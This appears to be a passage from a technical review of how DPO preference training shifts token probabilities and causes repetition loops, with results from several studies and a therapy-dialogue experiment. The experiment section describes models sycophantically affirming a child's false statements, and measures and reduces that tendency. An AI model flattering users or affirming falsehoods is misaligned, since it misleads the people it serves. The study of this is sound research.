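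Ren proves that when training lowers one token's probability, the most likely of the remaining tokens always gains probability. The effect is stronger when that token is already unlikely and when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens, as pretrained models usually do. DPO makes rejected answers steadily less likely, so the effect can strengthen as training goes on, although the shrinking weight in the DPO gradient counteracts this.

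The last row of the table is a problem for this account. DPO pushes the chosen token up while pushing the rejected one down. If both tokens follow the same text, the $p_i$ terms cancel and only the logits of B and D change, so A loses probability instead of gaining it. Razin and colleagues conclude that squeezing cannot fully explain displacement.

Ren accepts that the terms cancel at the first token where the two answers differ. But if one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", every later token follows a different prefix. The upward push in one context then no longer offsets the downward push in the other, and the squeeze can build up over the rest of the answer.

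He tested this on a small model with a 16-token vocabulary that predicts each token from the one before it. The chosen and rejected sequences were random and of equal length. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter, while training on both made them more peaked, usually around tokens that were already likely. Because the sequences were random, the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect is in real answers.

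Ren also tracked real models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from the training set. He trained them with SFT for ten epochs, then with DPO at the same learning rate. Under DPO, the probability of most answers fell much faster than under SFT, including that of random text that appeared in neither the chosen nor the rejected answer. He also recorded the model's most probable token at every position in each chosen answer, and the probability of this sequence of tokens rose steadily. The sequence need not form a sensible sentence, but its rise shows that the model was concentrating probability on its most probable tokens, which may make repetition more likely.

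Squeezing and the movement of $h$ lead to different predictions about which tokens gain probability. Squeezing favours the token that was already most likely. But in the OLMo experiment with "No" over "Never", the chosen token was already the most likely, at 0.85, and it lost almost all of its probability. That result fits the explanation from unembeddings much better. Ren's measurements fit squeezing better, and they come from longer answers, where the terms do not cancel. Both mechanisms can operate in the same training run, and no experiment here separates their contributions.

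### Curvature and easy negatives

Some later work, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for the same effect. That paper traces the effect to the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes from point to point. In its analysis, when updates lower an answer's probability, the gap between the model's predictions and their targets grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most.

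Their remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training technique. It first shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient from that point to update the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss is flat. Luo and colleagues shift only the output layer, which adds almost no overhead. They report consistent gains over plain DPO for three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. These gains fit their theory, but a flatter loss could also help for reasons unrelated to squeezing.

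Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, study models that take images as well as text. They blame "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives a very low probability, such as a plainly wrong caption. The model learns little from these answers, but training can still push hard against them. They argue that over a wide range of moderately easy pairs, DPO's weight on each pair shrinks too slowly to prevent this.

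They therefore multiply the rejected answer's part of the margin by a cooling weight

$$w = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is a threshold and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight changes. With a threshold of −3 and $\tau = 1$, an answer that averages −3 has a weight of 0.5, and one that averages −6 has a weight of 0.05.

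On a model with 72 billion parameters, the full method beat both SFT and DPO on every captioning and question-answering benchmark tested. For instance, on MMMU, a test of questions about images, SFT scored 71.8, DPO 71.1 and the new method 74.6. The method also changes the SFT stage and uses mostly on-policy rejected answers, so these scores alone don't show that the cooling weight caused the gains. Zhang and colleagues say their ablations, which remove one component at a time, show that it was the main cause.

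The push against rejected answers also has benefits. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO loss into a part that raises the probability of chosen answers and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. Early in training, the second part mainly restrained the first. Later it began to shape the model's behaviour on material unlike the training data, which the paper suggests may help DPO generalise better than SFT. Removing the push altogether could therefore do more harm than good.

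### When both answers are good

Preference datasets contain many pairs in which neither answer is much better than the other. Yang and colleagues found a pair in UltraFeedback where both answers were simply "Female." In another, the chosen answer was "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one was "Dan got coke out of the cooler." The first pair is harmless under DPO because its gradients cancel. Training on the second can lower the probability of a correct answer.

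*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives an example where a reward model scored the two answers in a pair 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. DPO treats this pair the same as one with scores of 0.95 and 0.10. After DPO, the example model's answers became verbose and earned low rewards. Lan's method adjusts the weight of the rejected answer using prior knowledge of the answers' quality.

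Yang and colleagues use a simpler correction. They multiply the rejected answer's part of the margin by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. In the notation used for gradient entanglement, the chosen answer then changes by about

$$C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - f\, g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

If the inner product is positive, a smaller $f$ helps the chosen answer. Yang and colleagues found that the inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs with an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. But a smaller $f$ also reduces the margin, and they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1.

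The correction also means that the two answers' effects on their shared opening no longer cancel exactly. Each opening token now has a weight of 1 from the chosen answer and $-f$ from the rejected one, so training raises its probability with a net weight of $1 - f$. Part of the method's benefit may therefore come from mild SFT on the text that both answers share.

### The case for and against small edits

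Two answers written independently differ in length, tone, layout and much else besides the quality that made a person prefer one of them, and DPO trains on all these differences. A pair made by correcting a single mistake avoids this, because only the edited words differ and the shared opening cancels out of DPO's loss. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2024) make the same argument for contrastive revisions, which are pairs made by having a language model make small improvements to a weaker answer.

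According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2024) showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance, meaning few changes are needed to turn one answer into the other, can cause displacement. Pal and colleagues also proposed the DPO-Positive penalty against displacement.

For example, suppose training raises the probability of the corrected word from 0.3 to 0.6, which adds 0.69 to the chosen answer's log-probability, while 50 shared words after the edit each lose 2% of their probability, as Yuan and colleagues' analysis allows. Those losses subtract 1.01, so the chosen answer becomes less likely even though the corrected word became more likely. The gain on the corrected word can't exceed 1.20, because the word's probability can't exceed 1, but the loss grows with the number of shared words after it.

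Hardly anyone would notice the displacement in this example, because a word whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88 is still by far the most likely.

Razin and colleagues also found that edit distance didn't predict displacement in ordinary datasets. When they ranked UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the chosen answers gained probability at almost every level, and the few drops were small. This limits how far Pal and colleagues' finding extends but doesn't refute it. UltraFeedback's answers come from different models, so even its most similar pairs are mostly not deliberate corrections of one mistake.

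### On-policy and extended data

The squeezing account suggests a different way to choose pairs. Pushing down an unlikely answer concentrates probability on the answers that were already most likely, so it is safer to reject answers the model is likely to write. On-policy data fits this because the model being trained wrote the answers. Ren offers this as the reason on-policy versions of DPO often outperform training on a fixed dataset. The drawback is that a person or an automated judge must assess each new answer.

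He proposes a substitute called "extend" that takes less compute: applying SFT to both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. The rejected answers then start out more likely, so pushing them down has a weaker squeezing effect. In his experiments, other answers lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the probability of the sequence made up of the model's most likely tokens dropped sharply when DPO began.

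Ren then had two AI judges compare this extended method with the usual one. Before DPO, the extended model won only about 47% of comparisons, which is unsurprising after training on bad answers. After two epochs of DPO, it won 52% according to Claude. After four, it won 60% according to Claude and 69% according to ChatGPT. Both methods still produced some degenerate answers, but the extended one produced fewer. Ren warns against using it when the rejected answers contain harmful material, because SFT would teach the model to write that material.

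Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment shows that on-policy data does not always prevent this damage. Training on on-policy pairs cut one model's refusal rate by more than half. When they used answers from a varied set of other models, labeled by human raters, the chosen answers gained probability and refusals did not decline. A model that nearly always refuses tends to produce two refusals when sampled twice. The rejected answer is then likely, which should limit squeezing, but it is also nearly equivalent to the chosen one.

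### When small edits should help

Two responses can be similar in meaning or in wording, and this distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between the advice to use minimal edits and the finding that similar pairs cause displacement. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this isn't something I'll assist with" share few words, but both refuse the request. "The clinic opens at nine" and "The clinic opens at ten" share all but one word, but only one gives the correct time. The refusal experiment is evidence against using pairs like the first, but it provides little evidence about pairs like the second.

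Even an edit that changes the meaning can lower the chosen answer's probability. Each token in a long shared ending after the edit can lose a little probability, and these losses add up. The edited word can also lose probability because of the same geometry that shifted probability from "No" to "Yes". For example, if the model's unembeddings place numbers along a line, training it to prefer "nine" to "ten" could raise the probability of "eight".

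It may also matter whether a developer creates the pair by correcting a mistake in an answer from the model in training or by inserting a mistake into a good answer. Both methods produce pairs with one small difference, but the rejected answer in a corrected pair is something the model wrote, while an inserted mistake may be a word the model would almost never choose. If Ren's account is right, inserted mistakes should cause more squeezing.

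Small edits should therefore work best when they fix an error the model actually makes, the fix changes the meaning, and little shared text follows it. Lai and colleagues include minimally edited pairs in their therapy-dialogue experiment, but a direct test would have to vary these properties one at a time. Researchers could keep the prompts and chosen answers fixed and change only the likelihood of the rejected word, the importance of the error, or the length of the shared ending. They would also need to record log-probabilities separately for the opening, the edit, and the ending.

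## How shifted probabilities become repetition

A small fall in a shared word's probability rarely changes what the model writes, but a small fall in the probability of the end-of-sequence token (EOS) is more likely to. If the software picks another token when the answer is already complete, the model keeps writing, and whatever it writes becomes part of its input.

### From a finished answer to a loop

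Suppose a model has just written "The clinic opens at nine and has parking behind the building." Before preference training, the probability that EOS came next was 0.9. Training lowers it to 0.5, which DPO can do because EOS comes after the first divergence. The squeezing effect that Ren describes can lower it further once another token is more probable than EOS. The lost probability goes to tokens that could begin another sentence.

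When a model continues past the point where its answer should have ended, SFT gives it little guidance about the next sentence, because the example answers stop at EOS. The model then relies mainly on the text already in the context, and a copy of the last sentence fits the topic, tone and grammar. After one copy, the input contains the sentence twice, which makes a third occurrence easier to predict. The model can still produce EOS at the end of each copy, but by then another repetition is more probable than it was before.

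There is separate evidence for several of these steps, but few experiments follow the whole sequence. Lai and colleagues recorded EOS probabilities in their therapy-dialogue models, and Meta's researchers reported repetition at the end of answers when they trained Llama 3 with DPO.

The method of picking tokens also affects whether the model repeats itself. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so if the probability of EOS falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and another token's rises to 0.51, the output continues instead of stopping. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, often 0.9. If the token that starts another copy has a probability of 0.92, it fills that set alone, and EOS cannot be picked at that step even if its probability is still 0.06. A gradual fall in the probability of EOS can therefore have no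 visible effect at first and then suddenly cause repetition.

### How many extra copies to expect

Let $p$ be the chance of stopping after each copy, and suppose that it stays the same however many copies the model has written. To produce exactly $k$ extra copies, the model must fail to stop $k$ times and then stop:

$$P(k) = (1-p)^k\, p, \qquad \text{average number of extra copies} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

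| Chance of stopping, $p$ | Average extra copies | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 77% |

If the probability of stopping after each copy falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the average number of extra copies becomes nine times as large. The same fall lowers the log-probability of an answer that stops after one copy by only 0.59, which is easy to miss in a sum over a hundred tokens.

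The formula assumes that the tenth copy is as easy to leave as the first. If each copy makes the next one more likely, it underestimates the problem. Suppose the chance of stopping starts at 0.5 and halves after every copy. The chance of never stopping is then

$$(1 - 0.5)(1 - 0.25)(1 - 0.125)\cdots \approx 0.29$$

so about 29% of outputs would run until they reached the length limit, and without a limit the average would be infinite. Halving is an invented rule, and a real model's chance of stopping may level off instead. If it levelled off at 0.02, the model would write 49 more copies on average from that point.

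### Why each copy makes the next more likely

The classic account of this failure is *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020), which found that decoding methods that search for the most probable text tend to produce dull or repetitive output, and proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu et al., 2022) studied repeated sentences and called the feedback "self-reinforcement". *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes the effect in three parts: a model tends to copy patterns from its recent context, repetition becomes more likely as earlier repetitions accumulate, and sentences that were initially likely reinforce themselves most.

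In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) fed a model a passage followed by many copies of "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" and recorded the probability of each next word in the copies. The probabilities rose quickly and then levelled off near 1.

They separate the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. At a given point inside a loop, let $a$ be the total probability of the tokens that continue it and $e$ the total probability of those that leave it, counting only tokens that the software is able to pick. The chance of staying for one more step is

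$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e}$$

Lee and colleagues call $e$ the escape mass. EOS is one of the tokens that can contribute to it. If $R$ is the chance of entering a loop and an output needs $\ell$ steps inside the loop to count as degenerate, they put the chance of a degenerate output at no more than

$$R \cdot \bar\rho^{\,\ell}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the highest value of $\rho$ in the loop. Halving $R$ halves this limit. Lowering $\bar\rho$ from 0.95 to 0.85 over 30 steps makes it about 28 times smaller. Strictly, the limit covers a single visit to the loop, and a model that leaves and comes back has more chances to get stuck.

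Changing a few tokens at the start of a loop can also prevent it. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations with an ordinary Llama model and found where the loop began in each degenerate output. They changed only the first two tokens there, choosing from the model's top two candidates, and let the model continue. The share of degenerate outputs fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with nucleus sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. The model therefore often had a good alternative that was nearly as likely as the loop.

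Those starting rates also show that a model can loop without any damage from preference training. The same model was over four times as likely to loop under greedy decoding as under sampling. To tell whether DPO caused repetition, researchers have to compare the model before and after training with the same decoding settings.

### R-4, Distinct-2 and overlong outputs

The 4-gram repetition rate (R-4) measures how many four-token sequences in an output have appeared in it before:

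$$\text{R-4} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different 4-grams}}{\text{total number of 4-grams}}$$

Distinct-2 is the number of different two-token sequences divided by the total number. More repetition raises R-4 and lowers Distinct-2. Another measure is the share of overlong outputs, which exceed a preset length or reach the generation limit.

The table shows the first two measures for "What type of machine is it?", the question the therapy model repeated. Each word counts as one token, as does the question mark.

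| Output | Tokens | R-4 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question once | 7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The question twice | 14 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| The question five times | 35 | 0.78 | 0.21 |

Both scores depend on length. If a 300-token answer with no other repetition ends by asking the same question twice, R-4 is only about 0.01, although a reader would notice the mistake. Long texts also repeat common phrases more than short ones do, so a model that learns to write more can score worse without looping. For this reason, Lee and colleagues stopped using n-gram repetition as their main diversity measure when output lengths varied between methods.

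Neither score shows whether repetition is appropriate, as it is in computer code, tables and song lyrics. Distinct-2 also falls when ordinary pairs such as "of the" recur, as they do in any long text. If researchers pool the outputs before counting word pairs, a model that starts every reply with the same greeting gets a lower score even when no single reply repeats anything.

The share of overlong outputs misses short loops that stop by themselves, and it can count a long answer as a failure even when the prompt called for one. It also groups different kinds of failure together. In *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), about half of the runaway outputs were true loops, such as endless line breaks. The other half kept reconsidering the problem in new words, with a repetition rate near zero, so R-4 would miss them.

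The measured rate of repetition also depends on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues found a repeated 8-gram in 46% of one model's answers, but a stricter test for loops and repeated whole sentences found a problem in only 4–6%. Lee and colleagues count an output as degenerate if a single repeated pattern covers at least 30% of it. That comes closer to what people mean by a loop, but it would miss a brief repetition at the end of a long answer.

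### Using DPO to remove loops

Several studies have used DPO to try to reduce repetition, with a clean answer as the chosen response and a looping answer as the rejected one. This suggests that sequence-level training doesn't always encourage repetition.

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, built preference pairs from repetitive answers to train two models of 7 and 29 billion parameters, following a method from a DeepSeek report. They searched an archive of their own models' answers for repetitions, such as a stretch of more than 20 characters that occurs seven or more times, and for cycles, in which the model repeats text until it fills its context. This gave about 40,000 pairs. They kept only pairs in which neither answer was unusually improbable under the model they were about to train, which left about 7,000 pairs for the smaller model and 6,000 for the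 larger.

| Model | Answers with cycles | Answers with repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 7B after SFT | 2.19% | 11.7% |
| 7B after DPO | 0.42% | 3.55% |
| 29B after SFT | 9.41% | 20.43% |
| 29B after DPO | 2.42% | 8.71% |

Both models looped before any preference training, and DPO cut every looping rate by more than half. Kutalev and Markoff chose training settings that did not lower the models' scores on general benchmarks, so DPO did not obviously harm other abilities. However, they tested the models on prompts that tended to cause loops, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. They also compared each DPO model only with its SFT version, and more SFT on the clean answers might have removed some of the loops without any rejected answers.

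Wang and colleagues encountered the problem in a system that explains banking software. It processed 20 transactions at a time, and in 75–80% of runs the model got stuck repeating itself until it reached the length limit. It repeated business rules, names in a list of program calls, or the closing statements of a diagram. A batch that normally took 28 minutes could take up to 160 minutes.

They built rejected answers with 2, 4, 8 or 16 repetitions and paired them with correct answers. To keep the model from memorising the known failures, they used variants of the original cases and checked that these also triggered repetition.

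| Task | Test cases | Repetition before DPO | Repetition after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 30 | 13–30% | 0% |
| List of program calls | 25 | 60% | 2% |
| Diagrams | 28 | 45% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the percentages are less precise than they look. One failure in 25 cases would be 4%, so 2% can't come from a single run of each case. It may be an average over several runs. Even zero failures in 30 independent cases would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

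After training only on rejected answers with 2 repetitions, failure rates were 5–8%, compared with 0–2% after training on those with 8 or 16. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer loops make better training examples, but there were so few test cases that the difference is about one or two answers per task.

Beam search, which keeps several candidate answers at once and compares their total probabilities, also solved the problem without any training, but only with a setting that ends the search as soon as enough candidates are complete. None of 20 runs had repetition with this setting, compared with 6 of 10 without it. The model evidently gave clean, complete answers enough probability for a better search to find them, even though greedy decoding kept missing them.

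### Why these pairs can help

The DPO gradient explains why pairs of correct and looping lists are unusually well suited to training a model not to repeat itself. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, both lists open with the same lines, then the correct list moves on to a new name while the looping list repeats the old one. The gradient terms for the shared opening cancel, so the first choice DPO directly corrects is whether to move on or repeat.

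The later copies probably add little to the push against the loop, because by then the model is nearly certain of each repeated token. Most of that push should therefore fall near the beginning of the loop, where Lee and colleagues found that a small change could prevent the repetition. Loops that the model wrote itself should also cause less squeezing.

The probability of EOS may also rise. If a rejected answer loops until it reaches the length limit, it has no EOS, while the chosen answer ends with one. DPO then directly raises the probability of EOS at the end of a complete answer, and the rejected answer has no EOS for DPO to make less likely. This depends on how developers prepare the data. If their software adds EOS to every answer, including those cut off in the middle of a loop, DPO will train the model against stopping there.

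Training on ordinary preference pairs can still cause repetition. In most of these pairs, both answers end properly, and the reason for preferring one has nothing to do with repetition. Training with the same loss can therefore make a model less or more prone to loops, depending on the dataset.

### When treatment causes other damage

Zhang and colleagues show how the treatment can fail. They converted Qwen3.8-27B so that each token is a single byte. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so the model makes three predictions to write one. Many of these predictions are nearly certain, so random sampling has few chances to break a loop. The converted model repeated itself before any preference training, and the original Qwen model also repeated itself in 2 of 10 samples on one long Chinese task.

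To reduce repetition, they sampled 61,600 answers from the model and sorted them into clean answers and bad ones, which had heavy repetition or hit the output limit. They then trained the model on pairs with a variant of DPO that divides each answer's score by its length and adds a term to keep the chosen answer likely.

The first attempt used 4,460 preference pairs and reduced repetition, lowering the share of bad answers from 11.9% to 7.7%. But it also cut accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems from 97.7% to 80.7% and increased the average output length on them from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens.

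In a second attempt, they first applied SFT to the model's own clean answers, choosing the shortest correct ones for logic problems, and then ran DPO on 7,004 pairs. The resulting model answered 92.7% of the mathematics problems correctly. This suggests that the extra SFT step protected much of the model's reasoning, although this attempt also used more pairs and more training steps.

A further round brought bad answers down to 0.2%, but mostly because the model had nearly stopped writing out its reasoning, which left it little opportunity to get stuck there. The model writes this reasoning in a separate block before its final answer. Of 252 answers with such a block, 211 had fewer than 60 characters in it. The median was 28 characters, compared with 136 and 210 in the two earlier rounds.

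Zhang and colleagues traced this to their choice of pairs. They had favoured short answers, and the shortest often had no working. In 99% of pairs, the rejected answer was longer, with a median of 4,918 bytes against 634 for the chosen one. Training could therefore reduce repetition by teaching the model to be brief. They then required the chosen answer's working to be in the same language as the rejected answer's and at least a quarter as long, and they matched total lengths as closely as possible.

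In another run, DPO on only 218 pairs for 28 steps increased repetition. The model ranked 37.5% of the pairs correctly, so it had not learned even the distinction in the training data. A run with 169 pairs did not help either. By contrast, SFT on 200 long prompts with clean answers lowered repetition on the long Chinese task from 20% to zero.

These are single runs, and nobody can retest the models because Zhang and colleagues deleted the weights from this part of the work. The small runs also can't show whether the problem was the number of pairs, their quality, or the training settings. The fall in reasoning is easier to explain, because the pairs directly rewarded it.

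### Comparing DPO with correction at the start of a loop

Lee and colleagues tested whether a more local signal works better. They used pruned models, which have had parts of the network removed to save memory and time. Pruning made loops more common. With nucleus sampling, the share of degenerate outputs rose from 5.9% to 12.4% or 15.4%, depending on which parts were removed.

Their method, RePAIR, starts with a looping output from the pruned model. It cuts the text just before the first repetition and has the original, unpruned model write a clean continuation from there. Let $\ell^+$ be minus the average log-probability per token of the clean continuation, and $\ell^-$ the same for the looping one. For each pair, the loss is

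$$\max(0,\; m + \ell^+ - \ell^-)$$

where $m$ is a fixed target. Once the clean continuation is ahead by $m$, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect, unlike in DPO.

One study trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and with RePAIR on the same preference pairs, then had each resulting model continue Wikipedia passages. The study's 4-gram repetition score is R-4 as a percentage, averaged over outputs. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

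| Training | R-4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 9.68% | 23.05 |
| DPO | 6.53% | 23.29 |
| RePAIR | 5.53% | 23.72 |

DPO reduced repetition about three-quarters as much as RePAIR did and raised perplexity less. Both models still repeated themselves far more than real Wikipedia text, which scored 1.10%.

Lee and colleagues present this as a comparison between sequence-level and token-level training, but the two methods also differ in other ways. RePAIR averages over the tokens of each continuation, has no reference model and stops training on a pair once it reaches the target. It also applies its loss to the whole continuation, including the many tokens after the loop begins, and DPO's direct signal starts at the same place. RePAIR reduced repetition more in this setup, but its token-level signal may not be the reason.

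Lee and colleagues collected 12,000 pairs but found that about 4,000 gave similar repetition rates to the full set. That is still nearly twenty times the 218 pairs used in the run that made the byte model worse, but the models and losses were too different to derive a minimum from the two results.

Their other method, FOCUS, reduced repetition without any preference pairs. It uses distillation, which trains the pruned model to match the original model's probabilities, and gives extra weight to tokens the original predicts confidently. In a separate test on the same model, ordinary distillation gave an R-4 of 9.99%. Adding RePAIR lowered it to 5.36%, using FOCUS instead lowered it to 3.82%, and the two together lowered it to 1.92%. Perplexity rose from 21.69 with ordinary distillation to 23.12 with both methods. Much of the repetition in these models therefore came from probabilities that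 pruning had distorted, and restoring them worked better than training the model to reject examples of loops.

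## An experiment on a therapy-dialogue model

The model that repeated "What type of machine is it?" came from an experiment by Lai and colleagues, who tested whether updates to shared text cause repetition. They trained several copies of a therapy model on the same preference pairs and changed only the training objective. For one copy they used plain DPO, and for another their own variant of it. In the rejected answer, the variant gives less weight to tokens shared with the preferred answer and more to tokens that differ.

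### The task and the preference pairs

The dialogues follow Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA), a therapy in which the therapist gives an instruction, waits for the child's response and rewards only a correct one. If a child says that apples are blue, the therapist shouldn't agree or offer praise, since that could teach the child the mistake. Language models often agree anyway, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Lai and colleagues count it as a failure when the model affirms a false statement or follows the child to an unrelated subject instead of returning to the question.

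The experiment used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-Chinese-8B-Chat and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 7,935 Chinese dialogues, some real and some synthetic, taught the models the style of the therapy. Both SFT and preference training used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

To build the preference pairs, Lai and colleagues took 500 dialogue histories from the training data and 100 from the test data. For each history, GPT-4.1 wrote two misleading replies from the child, one false and one evasive. The SFT version of Qwen then answered as the therapist. A sycophantic answer became the rejected one, and GPT-4.1 corrected it with as few changes as possible to produce the chosen one. If the answer was sound, it became the chosen one, and GPT-4.1 edited a failure into it to produce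 the rejected one. Lai and colleagues call this procedure Minimal Edit Data Augmentation (MEDA). An expert in autism therapy discarded about 9% of the pairs, which left 912 for training and 182 for testing.

The training set therefore mixes corrected mistakes with inserted ones. On the test cases, the SFT version of Qwen was sycophantic about 42% of the time. If the rate was similar in training, more than half of the rejected answers contain a failure that GPT-4.1 wrote into a good reply. Ren's account of squeezing implies that these inserted mistakes are riskier to train on than the corrected ones.

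The edits were also larger than "minimal" suggests. Chosen answers averaged about 16 characters and rejected ones about 13. The average similarity within a pair, based on edit distance, was only 37%. It was 47% for false statements and 26% for evasive replies, where the therapist has to go back to a different subject. In a separate check, GPT-4o marked the smallest sycophantic span in each of 503 failed replies, and the span covered 43% of the reply on average.

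Shared tokens therefore don't vastly outnumber difference tokens here, though they can in structured output. A correction may also change the first word, such as from "yes" to "no", which leaves no shared opening. If updates to shared text caused the repetition, much of the effect probably came from text after the point where the responses first differ.

### How TD-DPO weights tokens

Token-level Difference DPO (TD-DPO) first identifies which tokens the two answers share. It finds the longest stretch of text that occurs in both, marks it as shared, and repeats the search in the text on either side. Any tokens left at the end count as different.

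In an invented English example with each word as one token, the rejected answer is "Yes, excavators have wings. What colour are they?" and the chosen answer is "No, excavators have no wings. What colour are they?" The longest common stretch is "wings. What colour are they?", and the next is ", excavators have". This leaves one difference token in the rejected answer, "Yes", and two in the chosen answer, "No" and "no".

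TD-DPO then replaces DPO's margin with

$$m^* = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} w_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

where $y_{l,t}$ is the rejected answer's token at position $t$, and $w_t$ is 2 for a difference token and 0.5 for a shared one. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m^*)$, as before. In the example, training pushes down "Yes" with twice the usual weight and every other token of the rejected answer with half of it. All tokens in the chosen answer keep a weight of 1.

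Lai and colleagues tried a range of weights and got the least sycophancy with 2 and 0.5. They normally search for shared stretches by character and then map the result onto tokens, because Chinese tokens often don't line up with the words a person would edit. Comparing tokens directly gave almost the same results.

Training ran for three epochs in batches of 32, or about 86 updates, with a β of 0.08. DPO therefore caused the damage in a short run, with β close to the default that Rafailov and colleagues used.

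### Sycophancy and repetition after training

The table gives the results for Qwen on the 182 test cases, with GPT-4.1 as judge of sycophancy.

| Training | Not sycophantic | R-4 | Outputs of 30 or more tokens | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.24% | 0.98% | 2.20% | 9.54 |
| DPO | 86.81% | 4.13% | 10.44% | 17.76 |
| TD-DPO | 92.31% | 0.33% | 0.55% | 7.75 |

DPO trained the model in the intended behavior but made it less fluent, while TD-DPO trained that behavior at least as well without reducing fluency.

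The counts behind these percentages are small. About 4 outputs had 30 or more tokens after SFT, 19 after DPO and 1 after TD-DPO. If the other 163 DPO outputs were as short as the average SFT output, the 19 long ones averaged nearly 90 tokens, in a task where a good reply has about ten. R-4 also depends on a few outputs. An answer that repeats the same words many times can have an R-4 of about 90%. If the rest of the 182 answers had no repetition, eight such answers would give an average of 4%, and two would give the SFT model's 1%.

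TD-DPO's lead over DPO on sycophancy is less certain than the difference in fluency. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, TD-DPO succeeded in 168 cases on Qwen and DPO in 158. The counts were 169 and 160 with a human expert as the judge, but 165 and 162 with another AI judge, DeepSeek-V4. TD-DPO's lead was larger on Llama (88.46% against 78.57%) and Yi (89.01% against 79.67%). But Lai and colleagues measured repetition only on Qwen, so their results don't show whether DPO damaged Llama and Yi as well.

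TD-DPO's repetition stayed low when other models replaced GPT-4.1 in editing the training data. R-4 was 0.28% with DeepSeek-V3's edits and 0.19% with Qwen2.5-32B's. Sycophancy depended more on which model made the edits, and TD-DPO succeeded in only 85.71% of cases with Qwen2.5-32B's.

### Stopping and drift on shared tokens

To look for the cause of the loops, Lai and colleagues gave each model a test dialogue followed by the complete reference answer and measured the probability of EOS, meaning how likely the model was to stop there. The probabilities were substantially lower for DPO than for SFT, while TD-DPO's stayed close to SFT's.

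They then let each model continue from that point for 16 tokens, always taking the most likely token, and tracked the probability of EOS. The median stayed lower under DPO. They also counted the cases in which the probability never rose above 0.3. SFT and TD-DPO had nearly the same share of such cases, and DPO had more. With a threshold of 0.5, TD-DPO did slightly worse than SFT but clearly better than DPO.

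This fits the idea that a weaker tendency to stop leads to loops, because the DPO model often failed to recover after it missed the natural end. But a low probability of EOS at the end of the reference answer isn't always a fault. The DPO model may have learned to add a hint or a further question, as its longer chosen answers often would, in which case stopping after the reference answer would be premature. The 16-step test only partly addresses this, because a useful second sentence can also take 16 tokens.

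To measure drift, Lai and colleagues compared the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each reference answer's tokens before and after preference training. On difference tokens, the NLL changed by nearly the same amount under DPO and TD-DPO, but on shared tokens it changed more under DPO. This is the closest anyone in this literature comes to measuring the damage where the theory predicts it. However, the comparison shows only that drift and repetition occurred together, and too large an update could have caused both.

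The small drift under TD-DPO also has two possible explanations. Lai and colleagues attribute it to weaker updates on shared text. But the chosen answer still raises the probability of shared tokens with a weight of 1, while the rejected answer lowers it with a weight of 0.5, so TD-DPO may instead limit drift by training the model to write the shared text. In their measurements, about 40% of the chosen answer's gradient went to shared tokens, compared with about 20% of the rejected answer's.

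### Replies to ordinary dialogue

The older test set contains 100 real therapy dialogues with 1,989 turns. These dialogues were not built to provoke sycophancy, so they can be used to check whether training on the new pairs made the model worse at ordinary therapy dialogue. BERTScore measures how similar in meaning a reply is to the reference reply, and NLL is higher when the model assigns the reference reply a lower probability.

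| Training | R-4 | Outputs of 30 or more tokens | BERTScore | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.58% | 2.36% | 70.74 | 2.25 |
| DPO | 4.34% | 13.52% | 69.58 | 2.71 |
| TD-DPO | 0.94% | 2.92% | 69.74 | 2.51 |

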